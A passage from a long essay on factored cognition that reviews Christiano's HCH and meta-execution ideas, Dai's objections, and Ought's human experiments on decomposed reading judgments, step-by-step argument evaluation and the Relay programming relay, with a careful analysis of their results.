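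The limits are this tight for security. Some text might manipulate or corrupt the person who reads it, and in a tree the damage could spread from worker to worker. If there are few enough possible briefs, developers have some hope of ensuring that none of them does this. But in principle they could also record the worker's response to every brief and replace the person with a lookup table. Saunders points out that anyone who doubts that a large collection of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could.

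Christiano's way of working within these limits is *meta-execution*. Normally, a worker reads a question and decides what to do. In meta-execution, the worker sees only "What action should we take in context #1?", with the question hidden behind the pointer. In Ought's illustration, opening #1 reveals a question that "starts with word #2 and continues with words #3", and opening #2 reveals a word that starts with letter #4. A tree of workers now makes the decision that one worker made before. If this works for the exercise, the tree could hold an understanding of an operator as a structure of notes and pointers that no worker ever sees in full.

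Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argues that splitting a task into small pieces loses too much of the knowledge that people can't put into words. A translator's knowledge, for example, is stored in the brain in a form that only whole sentences in context bring out, so cutting the sentence into small pieces makes the knowledge inaccessible. Understanding a request and breaking it down helpfully also take skill that people can't fully explain, so splitting up that job makes the decomposition worse as well. Dai expects the workers to take everything too literally and not notice when a sentence is ambiguous.

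Christiano accepts much of this. In a passage that Dai quotes, he calls the result an "impoverished overseer" and says the scheme will lose certain abilities. He proposes to make up for them with outside reference texts, data and human experts. Dai replies that it's then unclear what the tree adds over training a system on those sources directly. Consulting an expert also brings back the original choice between large and small questions, because large ones might corrupt the expert and small ones won't draw out what the expert knows.

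Christiano and Dai tried this on a twenty-word sentence that begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". Christiano's workers would split the sentence in two every possible way, ask for the plausible meanings of each half, then ask which combinations made sense. This produces the obvious reading, in which some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still and others could. Dai had picked the sentence because it can also mean that the undisciplined children in general couldn't. Christiano thought the workers might find that meaning only after searching a very large collection of text or a long list of similar meanings.

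Christiano was more confident about images. He played a game a few times in which two debaters argued over what a picture showed by making simpler and simpler claims, from "it has pointy ears" down to the brightness of a single pixel, which the judge could look at. He came to believe that an honest debater can win quite easily. A comment under Saunders's post describes a harder case, in which the photographs show two people who look alike. Friends can tell them apart at once but may be unable to name a single difference, which would leave them with no simpler claim to make.

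In mathematics, the extreme case is Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced thousands of results through flashes of insight he couldn't explain. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) retells a story in which he was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task is to find the house for which the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288. A team of workers who knew nothing about the method could find it by trying all 451 street lengths. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction with further fractions nested in its denominator) that solved the whole class of such problems, and said he had known at once that the answer would take that form. Other mathematicians have been able to verify most of his results with reasoning broken down into words, but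 the post expresses doubt that such reasoning could reproduce the intuition that led to them.

This matters for safety as well as for mathematics. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano says his plan seems to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning. If some reasoning works but people can't understand it, a team can't properly supervise a system that uses it. One commenter on the Ramanujan post suggests that the tree could study such a system until it understood how it worked, but adds that this might take far more effort than running the system. Another, under *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, thinks Ramanujan's mind may not have been so different from those of other great mathematicians, and that imitating today's best would be enough. That may be right, but it fills the tree with prize-winning mathematicians, while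 the textbook example is about people who haven't read the book.

### Larger trees, stored answers and automatic splitting

The simplest reply to these objections is that people underestimate how large the tree can be. Christiano's confidence came partly from a game in which someone names a task that seems impossible to split and he proposes a way to split it. He found it very hard to get stuck. But the trees in this game are imaginary, and he admitted that working through the whole tree for Dai's sentence would be exponentially slow. John Wentworth doubts that more people would help, and he bases this on the experience of large firms.

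Storing answers makes some of these trees much smaller. If workers divide a twenty-word sentence in every possible way, and divide each part again, without storing answers, they ask 3¹⁹ questions about phrases, which is more than a billion. The sentence contains only 210 different phrases, so workers who share a record need to answer only 210 questions. This helps only when the same brief comes up again. The meaning of "the present" depends on whether the text is about time or birthdays, and once briefs include such background, exact repeats become rare. Pointers help if the worker can decide what to do without opening them. That works for finding the length of a list, but much less well for interpreting a phrase whose meaning depends on the rest of the page.

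A machine-learning system could also learn from many examples how to split problems. A system that could work out how to split the nilpotent exercise would have the understanding that the workers lack, and they would only have to check its suggestions. Dai also raised a difficulty with this idea, because a system that translates by decomposition has to learn explicit linguistics, which may be harder to learn than translation itself. A competitor who trained a system to translate directly would then have a working translator sooner. Christiano agreed that this is a general restriction on his approach.

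Letting workers see more would recover some of their tacit knowledge, but it would also bring back the risk that a text could corrupt them, which is why Christiano wanted short briefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky's general objection, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was that answering one problem seemed to make others worse. He couldn't see any single way of settling all the details that would make the whole scheme work.

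In the comments on *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Harth asked whether Christiano's plan could succeed even if nobody ever passed the textbook test by solving the hardest exercise with people who hadn't read the book. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, said it could. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve it without additional tricks, and he didn't think Ought had expected that either, since it had talked early on about automated splitting and stored strategies. Shah, who wasn't speaking for the organisation, thought Ought chose very hard tasks because success would support a case for safety, while failure wouldn't rule the approach out.

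Shah and Harth therefore expect the same result from a small trial of the textbook exercise, so a failure would not settle their disagreement. An easier comparison could still measure how much isolation hurts the work. As of July 2018, the only trials had been informal, with one person doing all the splitting and answering. Ought was then planning to have about five people do the same kind of work without seeing each other's parts.

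## Reading experiments with strict limits on what each person may see

By the end of 2018, Ought had run its planned trials, with more people than it first intended. Over two months it held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. For these questions, students read a passage of several hundred words and pick the best answer from a short list. Reading questions are convenient for studying context because an experimenter can control what each person knows, since someone who has opened only one paragraph doesn't know what is in the others. Someone who has read the whole passage can also check the group's answer.

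### Mosaic: ninety seconds per question

Participants worked in Mosaic, Ought's web app for trees of questions and answers. Each person saw one question at a time and, in six of the seven sessions, generally had 90 seconds to take a useful step, such as opening a pointer, asking a subquestion or answering. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person could read 360 words in that time, with none left to think or type.

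Software assigned each worker's next task and held back each question until its subquestions had answers. Ought originally planned for a human manager to do this, but the job was harder than expected. Dividing a problem adds this management work to the time that workers spend reading.

In these sessions, five- to ten-minute questions took at least one to two hours. That is 12 times as long if you compare the low ends of the two ranges, or the high ends. Comparing opposite ends gives 6 or 24 times. The slowdown could be larger, because Ought doesn't specify whether it means clock hours or labour hours, and with eight people working at once, one clock hour is eight labour hours. In one session the participants worked on five questions, which would have given each question about 1.6 labour hours from a group of eight. Across all the sessions, participants solved only a few of the problems they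 attempted.

Only part of this slowdown is context overhead. At the middle of each range, and assuming that Ought meant hours of labour, the group needs 90 minutes, or sixty turns of 90 seconds, for 7.5 minutes of actual work. If reading the brief were the only overhead, the formula W / (B − c) would imply 82.5 seconds of reading per turn, leaving 7.5 seconds for the task. The real reading time must be lower, because participants also spent time deciding how to split questions, typing them out and combining the answers. Some probably reread what others had already read, or followed branches that led nowhere. Ought didn't measure any of these activities separately.

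Inexperience also played a part. For example, participants hadn't agreed on whether to use all the time available for a subquestion or return any time they couldn't use well. Ought concluded that it needed a stable group who could practise together, and was confident that they could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. Even that wouldn't show how the overhead grows with passage length, since the passages were all short.

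### Character limits and oracles

A time limit covers reading, thinking and typing together. A participant who fails under a 90-second limit may have lacked context, or may have had enough context but run out of time. The frantic pace had this and other drawbacks, so Ought preferred a limit of about 400 characters of input and 400 of output. Four hundred characters is about 70 words, which takes under 20 seconds to read. This restricts context much more than the 90-second limit does, since someone could read about five times as much text in 90 seconds. But participants can think about what they read for as long as they like.

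If a group succeeds under a character limit, each person needs little context but may still need a lot of time. The character limit is therefore the better of the two limits for testing how large a brief must be.

Ought also introduced *oracles*, participants with unlimited budgets and all the background information. They answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works, so that everyone else could spend the hour on subquestions where this was in doubt. Suppose a question about the narrator's attitude leads to the subquestion "Which paragraph mentions the letter?" A group can obviously answer this by checking one paragraph at a time, so nobody would learn much from watching it do so.

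Oracles save a lot of time, but their answers may be better than a worker's would have been, because someone who has read the whole passage can often guess why a question came up. If asked what the narrator says about the letter, an oracle might add that he is lying, which a worker who had seen only that paragraph couldn't know. A tree with many oracles can therefore make the briefs look more adequate than they are, unless the oracles give only answers a worker could have given.

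### Two experts and a judge with 650 characters

Using oracles brought Ought close to factored evaluation. If experts can stand in for whole branches of a tree, someone has to choose which branches the participants should work through. Ought considered giving this choice to an adversary who wins by finding a branch where decomposition fails. This setup is close to a game in which an honest expert and a malicious one argue in front of a judge.

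Ought also made the change for a reason related to training machine-learning systems. In factored generation, people demonstrate good work for a system to imitate. A system that can't imitate it exactly will make mistakes, and the demonstrations don't show which mistakes are worse. When a judge picks the better of two answers, the system gets that information directly.

In the 2019 experiments, judges could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions, as in the album example. Ought illustrates the process with Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. Two experts have read the Wikipedia article about the project, and one claims that it could have worked while the other claims that it couldn't. The judge, who has never heard of it, asks for the best argument that one answer is better than the other, and then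 asks "How strong is that argument?"

A second judge receives only this last question and the experts' two answers to it. The judge can't tell what "that argument" refers to unless the question includes the argument or a pointer to it. The second judge can then ask something narrower, perhaps how quickly a block of frozen wood pulp melts in the North Atlantic. The hope is that questions become more self-contained further down the tree, until a judge can choose between two answers without asking anything else.

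By 2019, according to Ought, more than 60 people were spending a combined 150-plus hours a week on the experiments, about three times the total for all seven Mosaic sessions of 2018. But Ought hadn't shown that judges could reliably pick out the honest answer. Many trees grew too large to finish. In what Ought called an extreme example, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments and asked 42 subquestions over more than two months, and the judge at the top still hadn't chosen an answer.

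A tree can reach this size without being deep. If a judge asks all six questions and each leads to six more, the tree has 42 subquestions in two levels. A third level would add another 216. Each question needs two experts and a judge, so the 42 subquestions and the original question require 129 assignments, even if no judge has to return to a question after getting an answer.

Ought introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch so that trees would finish. The two experts agree to explore only one path down the tree, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. With six questions at each level, three levels contain 258 subquestions, but the experts argue about only three of them. This reduction depends on the experts, who have read the whole text and can tell which question decides the dispute. A judge limited to 650 characters could hardly make that choice. It also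 helps if one question decides the dispute. When the truth depends on a dozen small hints in different parts of a review, no single branch contains enough of them to settle it.

Ought had also expected players to discover good strategies by trying to win. Instead, many found tricks that suited the rules of this particular game and might not work elsewhere. In one strategy that looked more promising, the judge always asked the experts what procedure to use for deciding between their answers, and then followed it. In another, each expert laid out a complete argument in a standard format before any judging began. In both, the experts do much of the work of splitting up the problem. Ought didn't think any of the strategies was good enough on its own.

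Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, wrote that the experiments up to then were meant to get feedback on the set-up, which was changing a lot from week to week, and not to collect data about decomposition itself. Their results are therefore not a reliable measure of success rates.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought published the next round, the first to produce figures worth comparing, in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert wrote out the whole argument in advance, as in the strategy with the standard format, and each judge assessed one step of it instead of asking questions as before.

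The expert read a randomly chosen review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to think the claim at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. Either way, the expert then made a case for it. A second expert picked out quotations from the review to undermine the case. Judges saw each claim in one of these versions:

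- At *depth 0*, they saw only the claim.
- At *depth 1*, they saw the claim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and up to 200 characters of rebuttal.
- At *depth 2*, the expert had divided the claim into subclaims, each with its own quotations. Some judges decided whether the quotations supported one of the subclaims. Others decided whether the claim would be true if all the subclaims were.

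An argument at depth 2 had 4.2 steps on average. At least four people judged each step, and each gave a probability. To combine these, Ought chose a percentile and a threshold. Suppose four judges give a step 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails if the threshold is 50%. Ought counted the whole claim as false if any step failed.

Ought had 51 arguments and focused on the 49 in which every step had enough judgments. It collected 2,722 judgments on those 49, including 1,552 at depth 2. That is about 32 judgments for each depth-2 argument, on a review one person could read in a few minutes.

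Judges could tell almost nothing from the bare claims. When they had to guess, they got 20 of the 51 right. Any success they had at depths 1 and 2 therefore had to come from the evidence.

In the results below, *precision* is the share of accepted claims that were true, *recall* is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, and *accuracy* is the share of all claims that the judges classified correctly. Ought considered accepting a false claim worse than rejecting a true one, so for each depth it looked for the settings with the highest recall among those with precision above 80%.

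| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Percentile | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 72nd | 59% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 30th | 69% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1st | 23% |

Calling every claim false would give an accuracy of 0.51. The judges at depth 2 did better and accepted only one false claim, but they rejected more than half of the true ones.

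Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, which inflates all these figures. At depth 0, for example, judges had no evidence, yet the best settings give a precision of 1.00 because the only two claims that pass happen to be true. At depth 2, the best settings amount to rejecting a step if practically any judge gives it less than 23%. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50% instead, precision falls from 0.91 to 0.60 and accuracy from 0.69 to 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy is 0.55, no better than at depth 0.

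Depth 2 also isn't clearly better than depth 1. The judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim, and Ought says its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. Some judges at depth 2 also had an advantage, since those who weighed the subclaims could see up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1, though part of this was standard wording that told them nothing new. So the experiment gives some evidence that people can judge an argument from short quotations, but very little that dividing the argument further helps them.

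### Disagreement between judges

Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. They were also too trusting, and their average judgment was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert had deliberately made a false claim. This made the lowest judgments especially useful, because averaging would have let more false claims through.

When one failed step makes the whole argument fail, this disagreement leads judges to reject more true claims as steps are added. If sound steps all have the same chance of passing, independently of one another, and judges accept 42% of true claims with 4.2 steps per argument, then each sound step passes about 81% of the time. A third layer, with the same number of branches at each point, would bring the argument to about 14 steps, and the judges would accept only 5% of true claims.

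Ought hoped to move on to trees of depth 5 and eventually to claims about whole collections of books. A tree of depth 5 would have about 150 steps, and to keep accepting 42% of true claims, the judges would have to pass 99.4% of sound steps. At the same rate of 7.5 judgments per step, one claim would require over 1,100 judgments. These figures are rough, since smaller steps should be easier to judge and a rule like Most Interesting Branch would avoid judging most of them. But dividing a problem into pieces that need less context produces more pieces, so the judges have to be more reliable on each.

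It's hard to know how much of the disagreement came from missing context, because Ought didn't have a comparison group of ordinary judges who read the whole review. Ought treated the experts' opinions as the truth, but some were doubtful. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, Ought counted nine false claims that passed and twelve true ones that failed. (The precision of 0.60 implies that eight false claims passed, so one of Ought's figures is off by one.) Ought later decided that eight of these 21 claims weren't clearly true or false.

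Other features of the experiment may have made the task easier than usual. The experts were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose and were told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 argument. The claims were also never far from what the review said. And because there weren't enough participants, many people judged more than one step of the same argument, which gave them context they weren't supposed to have. Ought asked them about this and left out the judgments of those who said it had affected them.

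### Context that no short quotation can replace

Some of the errors happened because a judge who sees only a short quotation can reasonably reach the opposite conclusion from someone who has read the whole review. With the supposed high-school activists, the false claim looked over 60% likely from the quotation but under 10% likely from the full review. The odds went from at least 3 to 2 in favour to at least 9 to 1 against, so the rest of the review must reduce them by a factor of at least 13.5. One sentence of under 200 characters giving the activists' ages would easily do this. But Ought found that in some reviews the relevant context was scattered over the whole text, which could be as long as 5,000 characters.

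To see why scattered context is difficult, suppose (with invented numbers) that a review contains five hints that the activists are adults, and each reduces the odds of the claim by a factor of 1.7. Together they reduce the odds by a factor of 14, so a judge who starts at 60% has to see all five to get to just under 10%. A single hint brings the judge down only to 47%. If each hint takes 100 characters to quote and the rebuttal has room for two, the judge still thinks the claim is 34% likely. Giving one hint to each of five judges doesn't help either, because each still thinks the claim is about as likely as not.

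That person doesn't need the full text if someone trustworthy states the hints as plain facts. "One of them has finished college" takes 32 characters, so five hints of this length would fit in a 200-character brief. Quoting the hints with enough context to make them clear might require including most of the review.

Praise that a reviewer never states directly is harder to shorten. The paragraph about Ruth's humiliations is about 750 characters long, and its first sentence alone is over the 200-character limit. Ruth deals with a racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic behind a truck belching smoke, and meets a man in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. Listing these events as facts would leave out the praise, which comes across in how the reviewer tells them. Ought describes a similar difficulty with avant-garde films. A reviewer might spend two paragraphs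 describing the scenes that make a film unusual without ever using the word "avant-garde".

An expert could write "The reviewer describes Ruth's troubles with sympathy" and pass that up the tree, but whoever checks the claim has to read all or most of the paragraph in one piece. The smallest adequate brief for that worker is as long as the text that has to be read together to make sense. For the claim about Ruth, that is a paragraph, and it would still be a paragraph if the review were ten times as long. If a review is ironic from beginning to end, the worker may need all of it, and the brief then grows with the review. Ought's reviews were all about a page long, so the experiment provides no evidence about which case is more common in longer texts.

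It also doesn't show that scattered context is the main reason for errors. Ought lists ambiguous or figurative evidence as a reason for three of the nine false claims that passed, and ambiguous or indirect evidence for six of the twelve true claims that failed. It gives other reasons as well in all but one of these cases. Experts' mistakes in writing the claims or choosing the evidence contributed to eight of the twelve failures of true claims. The most common reasons false claims passed were that individual steps were too complex and that judges didn't notice missing evidence, each of which applied to eight of the nine.

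One of these arguments was about a review of a film banned in China. The claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's *political statement* had reached the rest of the world. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading despite the ban, but nothing in them connected the two. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges could have noticed the missing connection without reading the review, but they didn't.

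The second expert had seen the gap in the argument but couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no sentence in the review reads "I'm not glad about the political part." One quotation can prove that a review contains a statement, but not that the statement is missing, which requires going through the whole review.

### Remedies and later experiments

Ought suggested letting the second expert reply with claims as well as quotations. The rebuttal could then be "The activists are adults", with its own supporting quotations and its own rebuttal. Another judge would check that claim, so the judge of the original claim could read one line without having to take the expert's word for it. For indirect evidence such as the paragraph about Ruth, Ought proposed deeper trees. It also wanted to simplify individual steps, train people to deal with figurative language, and have several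 people check each claim before anyone built an argument on it.

Ought hadn't tried any of these remedies when it published the results. It had ended its factored-evaluation experiments with people in late 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool for forecasting and later for reviewing research literature. Stuhlmüller described the later work on Elicit as a natural continuation of these experiments, with language models doing the subtasks that participants had done.

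Two experiments by other researchers have some bearing on whether explanations would help judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges answered multiple-choice questions about a long passage, such as what showed that a space pilot called Si was humble. They had 90 seconds with the passage, too little time to read it through and find the answer, along with written arguments that referred to numbered quotations. The arguments didn't help them answer the questions.

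The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), tested the arguments under more favourable conditions. It added counter-arguments, allowed five minutes per judgment, and kept only the better half of the 32 judges from a trial run. It compared judges who had the passage and quotations with judges who also had arguments for both answers. Again, the arguments made no useful difference. The earlier research that the follow-up builds on found that the quotations did help.

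Showing judges where to look in a text helped them under time pressure, but adding two opposing explanations of what the quotations meant did not. This is only a weak reason to doubt that rebuttals in the form of claims would have helped Ought's judges, because the judges in 2022 could look at the passage themselves and weighed each argument as a whole, whereas Ought wanted a separate judge to check every claim in the rebuttal against the text.

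## The Relay experiment: programming in ten-minute turns

In the reading experiments, Ought decided how much text each person could see. In Relay, which ran from September to November 2018, players could read everything earlier players had left them, and the only limit was ten minutes per turn. Ben Goldhaber, who built the web app and ran the experiment, wanted to see how people would divide up a problem if the software didn't make them use questions and subquestions, as Mosaic did.

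The problems came from Project Euler, a public collection of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. Each problem used in Relay would take one person roughly 20 to 90 minutes. Each player worked for ten minutes with the problem statement, a shared document for notes and a code editor, then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

An earlier proposal for a game of this kind used a Project Euler problem about cubes. The cube of 345 is 41063625, and its digits can be rearranged to make two other cubes, 56623104 and 66430125, giving a set of three cubes with the same digits. The task is to find the smallest cube that belongs to a set of exactly five.

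Sorting the digits of each cube in ascending order is much quicker than trying every rearrangement, because a twelve-digit number can have over a hundred million of them. All three cubes above become 01234566 when sorted, so a program only has to group the cubes that give the same result and look for a group of five. Someone who thinks of this can write the program in about ten minutes, but could easily spend an afternoon on it otherwise.

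The programmer who proposed the game thought he would probably solve this problem in five hours but wouldn't get far in ten minutes. Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah predicted that a relay would take more than fifty times as long as one person, or over 250 hours (1,500 turns). He suspected it would never finish unless the problem reached someone who could solve it all in a single turn. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, but that the fifth player might ignore the first four and work out the answer alone. Most of Relay's problems were closer to the 45-minute kind.

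### Four solved problems out of forty

In its update at the end of 2018, Ought reported that 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems in 47 hours of work. They solved four of the problems. A fuller account from 2020 gives slightly different totals of 103 people and 48 hours.

A capable programmer who took 20 to 90 minutes per problem would need between 13 and 60 hours for all forty. The relay players spent about as much time as that programmer might have needed, but solved only a tenth of the problems. According to the 2020 account, the relay was less efficient than one person working alone. That is probably right, but nobody ran a controlled comparison in which similar people tried the same problems by themselves.

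Such a comparison would matter because the players' skill varied widely. According to Ought, some of them couldn't have solved these problems even without a relay. If only one player in four could solve a typical problem alone, forty players working separately on one problem each would solve about ten, and the relay's four would look less bad.

Many problems also got little working time. The average problem received seven turns, or 70 minutes, which should often be enough if reading the notes takes no time. But 15 of the 40 problems had fewer than five turns, so each got at most 40 minutes of work. However good the notes were, players normally couldn't solve a problem in that time if it would take one person 90 minutes. One problem went through 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on it in total.

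Players averaged fewer than three turns each, so most had little chance to improve. Someone with ten minutes tends to try to get as close to the answer as possible, but the group may do better if that person makes a small contribution and leaves things in good order. Ought found that people tended to need several attempts to get a feel for working this way, so many may have stopped playing just as they were learning it.

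### Ten pages of notes

One player later recalled that some problems were easy to pick up, with partial solutions that were easy to follow. Others came with a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, the player spent the full ten minutes reading the problem and the notes, and had no time left even to restate them more simply for the next person.

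You would expect that from the length alone. At 240 words a minute, a person can read 2,400 words in a ten-minute turn, so ten pages fit only if they average no more than 240 words each. An ordinary page has about twice as many. The player also needs time to understand the notes and look at the code.

Failed attempts probably account for much of this growth. When a player writes a working function, later players can use it after reading one line about what it does. A failed approach needs more explanation. If a player working on the cubes problem writes only "grouping didn't work", the next player can't tell whether grouping is a bad idea or the code had a bug. A useful note would explain what the player tried, how far they got and why they stopped. After a dozen failures, those explanations can be longer than the program.

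Players could skip the notes and start again from the problem statement, which gave them nearly the full ten minutes to think. But then they might repeat a failed approach, and the relay would become a series of separate ten-minute attempts. This works only if someone can solve the problem in ten minutes, however many people join.

Longer turns would leave a larger share of each turn for programming, since the notes would take no longer to read. Shah later said he would have been significantly more optimistic about the relay with 30 minutes per person, even on somewhat harder problems.

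### A primality test and a one-line bug

The player with the ten-page documents made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step. One problem about prime numbers needed a fast primality test, which is code that checks whether a number is prime. The player could write one in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

This is close to an ideal self-contained subtask. The brief is a single sentence, and the next player can check the result by trying it on a few known primes. But what counts as "fast" depends on the larger problem. To test a number below a million, a program can try dividing it by everything up to 1,000. For a fifteen-digit number, the same method may take over 30 million divisions, which is far too slow if there are thousands of numbers to test. The brief should therefore say how large the numbers get. That adds only a few words, but the writer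 has to work out the limit from the larger problem. Someone also had to realize that a primality test would help.

Bugs were much harder to hand over. In the chain of 41 players, an error in one line of code survived to the end. To find it, a player had to understand both what the problem required and what the code actually did.

The cubes problem can illustrate how such an error stays hidden, though this example is invented and isn't the bug from Relay. In some programming languages, an ordinary whole-number variable can't hold anything above about 2.1 billion. A program that uses one to store cubes will find 41063625 when it looks for a set of three, so it passes the obvious test. But it will never find the answer for a set of five, which has twelve digits. The line looks normal and works as far as someone reading only the code can see, and someone who reads only the problem doesn't know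 what kind of variable the program uses. A player who knows both could fix the error in seconds, but may have used up the turn learning them.

Because the players were mostly strangers, they had little reason to trust each other's code, and Ought confirms that people sometimes introduced bugs. A player who rechecks all the earlier code has less time for new work, and one who doesn't may build on a mistake. The judges of film reviews had the same difficulty with statements they couldn't verify.

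### Tags, tests and tidying

Players gradually developed ways to make the handover easier. At first they pushed a problem as far as they could and left haphazard notes. Later they used tags to mark different kinds of note, so that a successor could find the relevant ones, and wrote out what to do next. Ought picked out three practices that seemed helpful:

- Players used part of a turn to prepare the next one, by organizing the notes or restating the problem in simpler terms.
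- They wrote tests for the parts of the program.
- They kept a list of tasks and marked which were ready to start and which someone still had to make more concrete.

A successor who can run a test in a second doesn't have to read the code it covers. In the cubes problem, the example with three cubes is a ready-made test. But as the invented bug shows, a test covers only the cases its author thought of.

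Tidying the notes takes time now but saves reading time later. Suppose the notes take six minutes to read, which leaves each player four minutes for the problem. If one player spends those four minutes cutting the reading time to three minutes, every later player gains three minutes, and the group makes up the lost time within two turns. But if the notes take ten minutes to read, nobody has time to shorten them, so a group has to start tidying before the notes get that long.

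Someone who read about the experiment suggested that every few turns, one player should only organize the notes. Otherwise, the reader thought, players would try to understand the document so they could write code, get frustrated, and start tidying only when most of the turn was gone. The player who had described the ten-page notes replied that in at least one document, people had come up with this plan themselves.

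In the invented relay described earlier, the players could do at most 68 minutes of useful work in total. If every fifth player spends the whole turn cutting the notes back to the original two minutes of reading, the other four do 8, 7.5, 7 and 6.5 minutes of work. That makes 29 minutes for every five turns, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. A 70-minute job, which was impossible without tidying, now takes twelve turns.

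This only works if everything later players need to know fits into two minutes of reading. For the cubes problem it probably does, since the grouping idea takes two sentences to explain. If the problem has a dozen interacting parts, or if nobody can yet tell which of the failed approaches will matter, a two-minute summary will leave out something important. The person doing the tidying has at most ten minutes, and may not learn enough in that time to choose what to keep.

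After the experiment, Goldhaber wanted players to be able to hide details, as in a collapsible outline, so that the next player would see only what the last one thought necessary. This is much like using pointers. He also found it useful to decide first what each part of a plan should return. "Look into primes" could produce anything from a paragraph to a program. With "return a function that checks whether a number is prime", the worker knows when the job is done and the next person knows what to expect.

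Ought didn't claim to have learned much about which strategies for splitting up problems work best. It began running Relay with small teams whose members could practise together, which would also make it easier to trust earlier code.

### How badly did it go?

John Wentworth gives a much harsher account, which he heard from a participant. In this version, the shared document was mostly useless. People spent their turns catching up and summarising, repeated each other's work and made little cumulative progress. Eventually someone, supposedly usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in one turn.

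Wentworth thought this confirmed what he already expected, and he says he was writing a one-sided rant. He remembers five-minute turns but wasn't sure of that, and the organisers gave ten minutes in both of their accounts. He also seems to remember the experiment as still to come in the summer of 2019, but it had ended the previous November. The story may still be right, but these mistakes are a reason not to rely on its details. "Usually the same person" can't mean much either, since only four problems were solved.

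The two participants' accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone who took three turns saw at most three of the 40 problems, so one player could get mostly hopeless documents while another got a few good ones. Both describe losing turns to reading. They disagree about whether players ever built on each other's work, but in the primality test, a player did a useful piece without needing the whole problem.

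Wentworth's version raises a doubt about the successes, because if a strong programmer solved a problem by ignoring the notes, it counts as a success for the relay even though nobody divided the work. Shah had predicted this for the fifth player. Passing a problem to many people of unequal skill makes it more likely that one of them will see the answer at once or will have met the problem before. To find out whether the relay itself helped, you would have to check how much of each final program came from earlier turns.

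Goldhaber judged that the experiment hadn't been particularly informative about factored cognition. The groups found the problems hard, and he couldn't say whether this was because of the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software. The problems may well have been an unfavourable choice. In the original proposal, the expected slowdown was less than twofold for building the visible part of a web app, where the next step is usually obvious and a player can improve the existing code without knowing much about its history. A Project Euler problem often depends on one idea, such as putting the digits in order, and finding that idea is hard to split across turns.

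### From relays to trees

Ten-page notes are a problem specific to relays, because a worker in a tree gets a new brief instead of the record of what everyone else tried. The growth in reading time in Relay is therefore poor evidence that briefs in a tree would grow too.

The original proposal for the game had a way to combine the two. The first player would put a stack of tasks at the top of the notes, such as:

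1. Investigate approach A and write a summary of how promising it is.
2. Do the same for approach B.
3. Do the same for approach C.
4. Read the three summaries and pursue the best approach. If it fails, write down what happened and return to the summaries.

Each player would take the top task and could add smaller tasks above it. If players read only the top task and whatever it refers to, they work through a tree of subtasks one at a time. The notes can then grow to ten pages without players having to spend more of their turns reading. Relay's players were free to work this way, and their task lists were a step towards it, but nothing stopped them from reading the rest of the notes or required them to write tasks that could stand alone.

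The difficulty of writing those tasks carries over to a tree. Relay's players could all see the full problem, yet they often failed to leave a clear next step. In a tree, most of the people writing briefs can't see the full problem, and their workers are less able to recover from a bad brief. A Relay player who found the notes confusing could go back to the problem statement, but a worker in a tree who is told to write a fast primality test, and not told how large the numbers are, has to guess or ask.

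The same applies to bugs. In the invented example, a tree worker might receive the brief "Write a function that returns the cube of a number." The worker writes it, tests it on small numbers and sends it back. The function meets the brief, but the worker can't know that the problem involves twelve-digit cubes. The person further up who knows this doesn't see the code. The words "the result may have twelve digits" would prevent the mistake and add almost no reading time, but whoever writes the brief has to think of including them.

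A tree also loses the shortcut in Wentworth's story. Anyone in a relay can ignore the notes and solve the problem outright, so 41 players give 41 chances for someone to have the right idea. In a tree where each worker sees only a subtask, only the person at the top has that chance.

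## Crowdsourcing and transmission studies: what paid strangers needed to be told

Someone writing a brief may not think to mention a fact they know and the worker needs, such as how large the cubes will get. Crowdsourcing researchers have looked for ways to draw out such facts. On sites like Amazon Mechanical Turk, a *requester* posts small jobs that strangers do for small payments. Most of these jobs need no background, because explaining a more complicated job can take the requester more effort than it saves.

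### Asking the requester for the right kind of context

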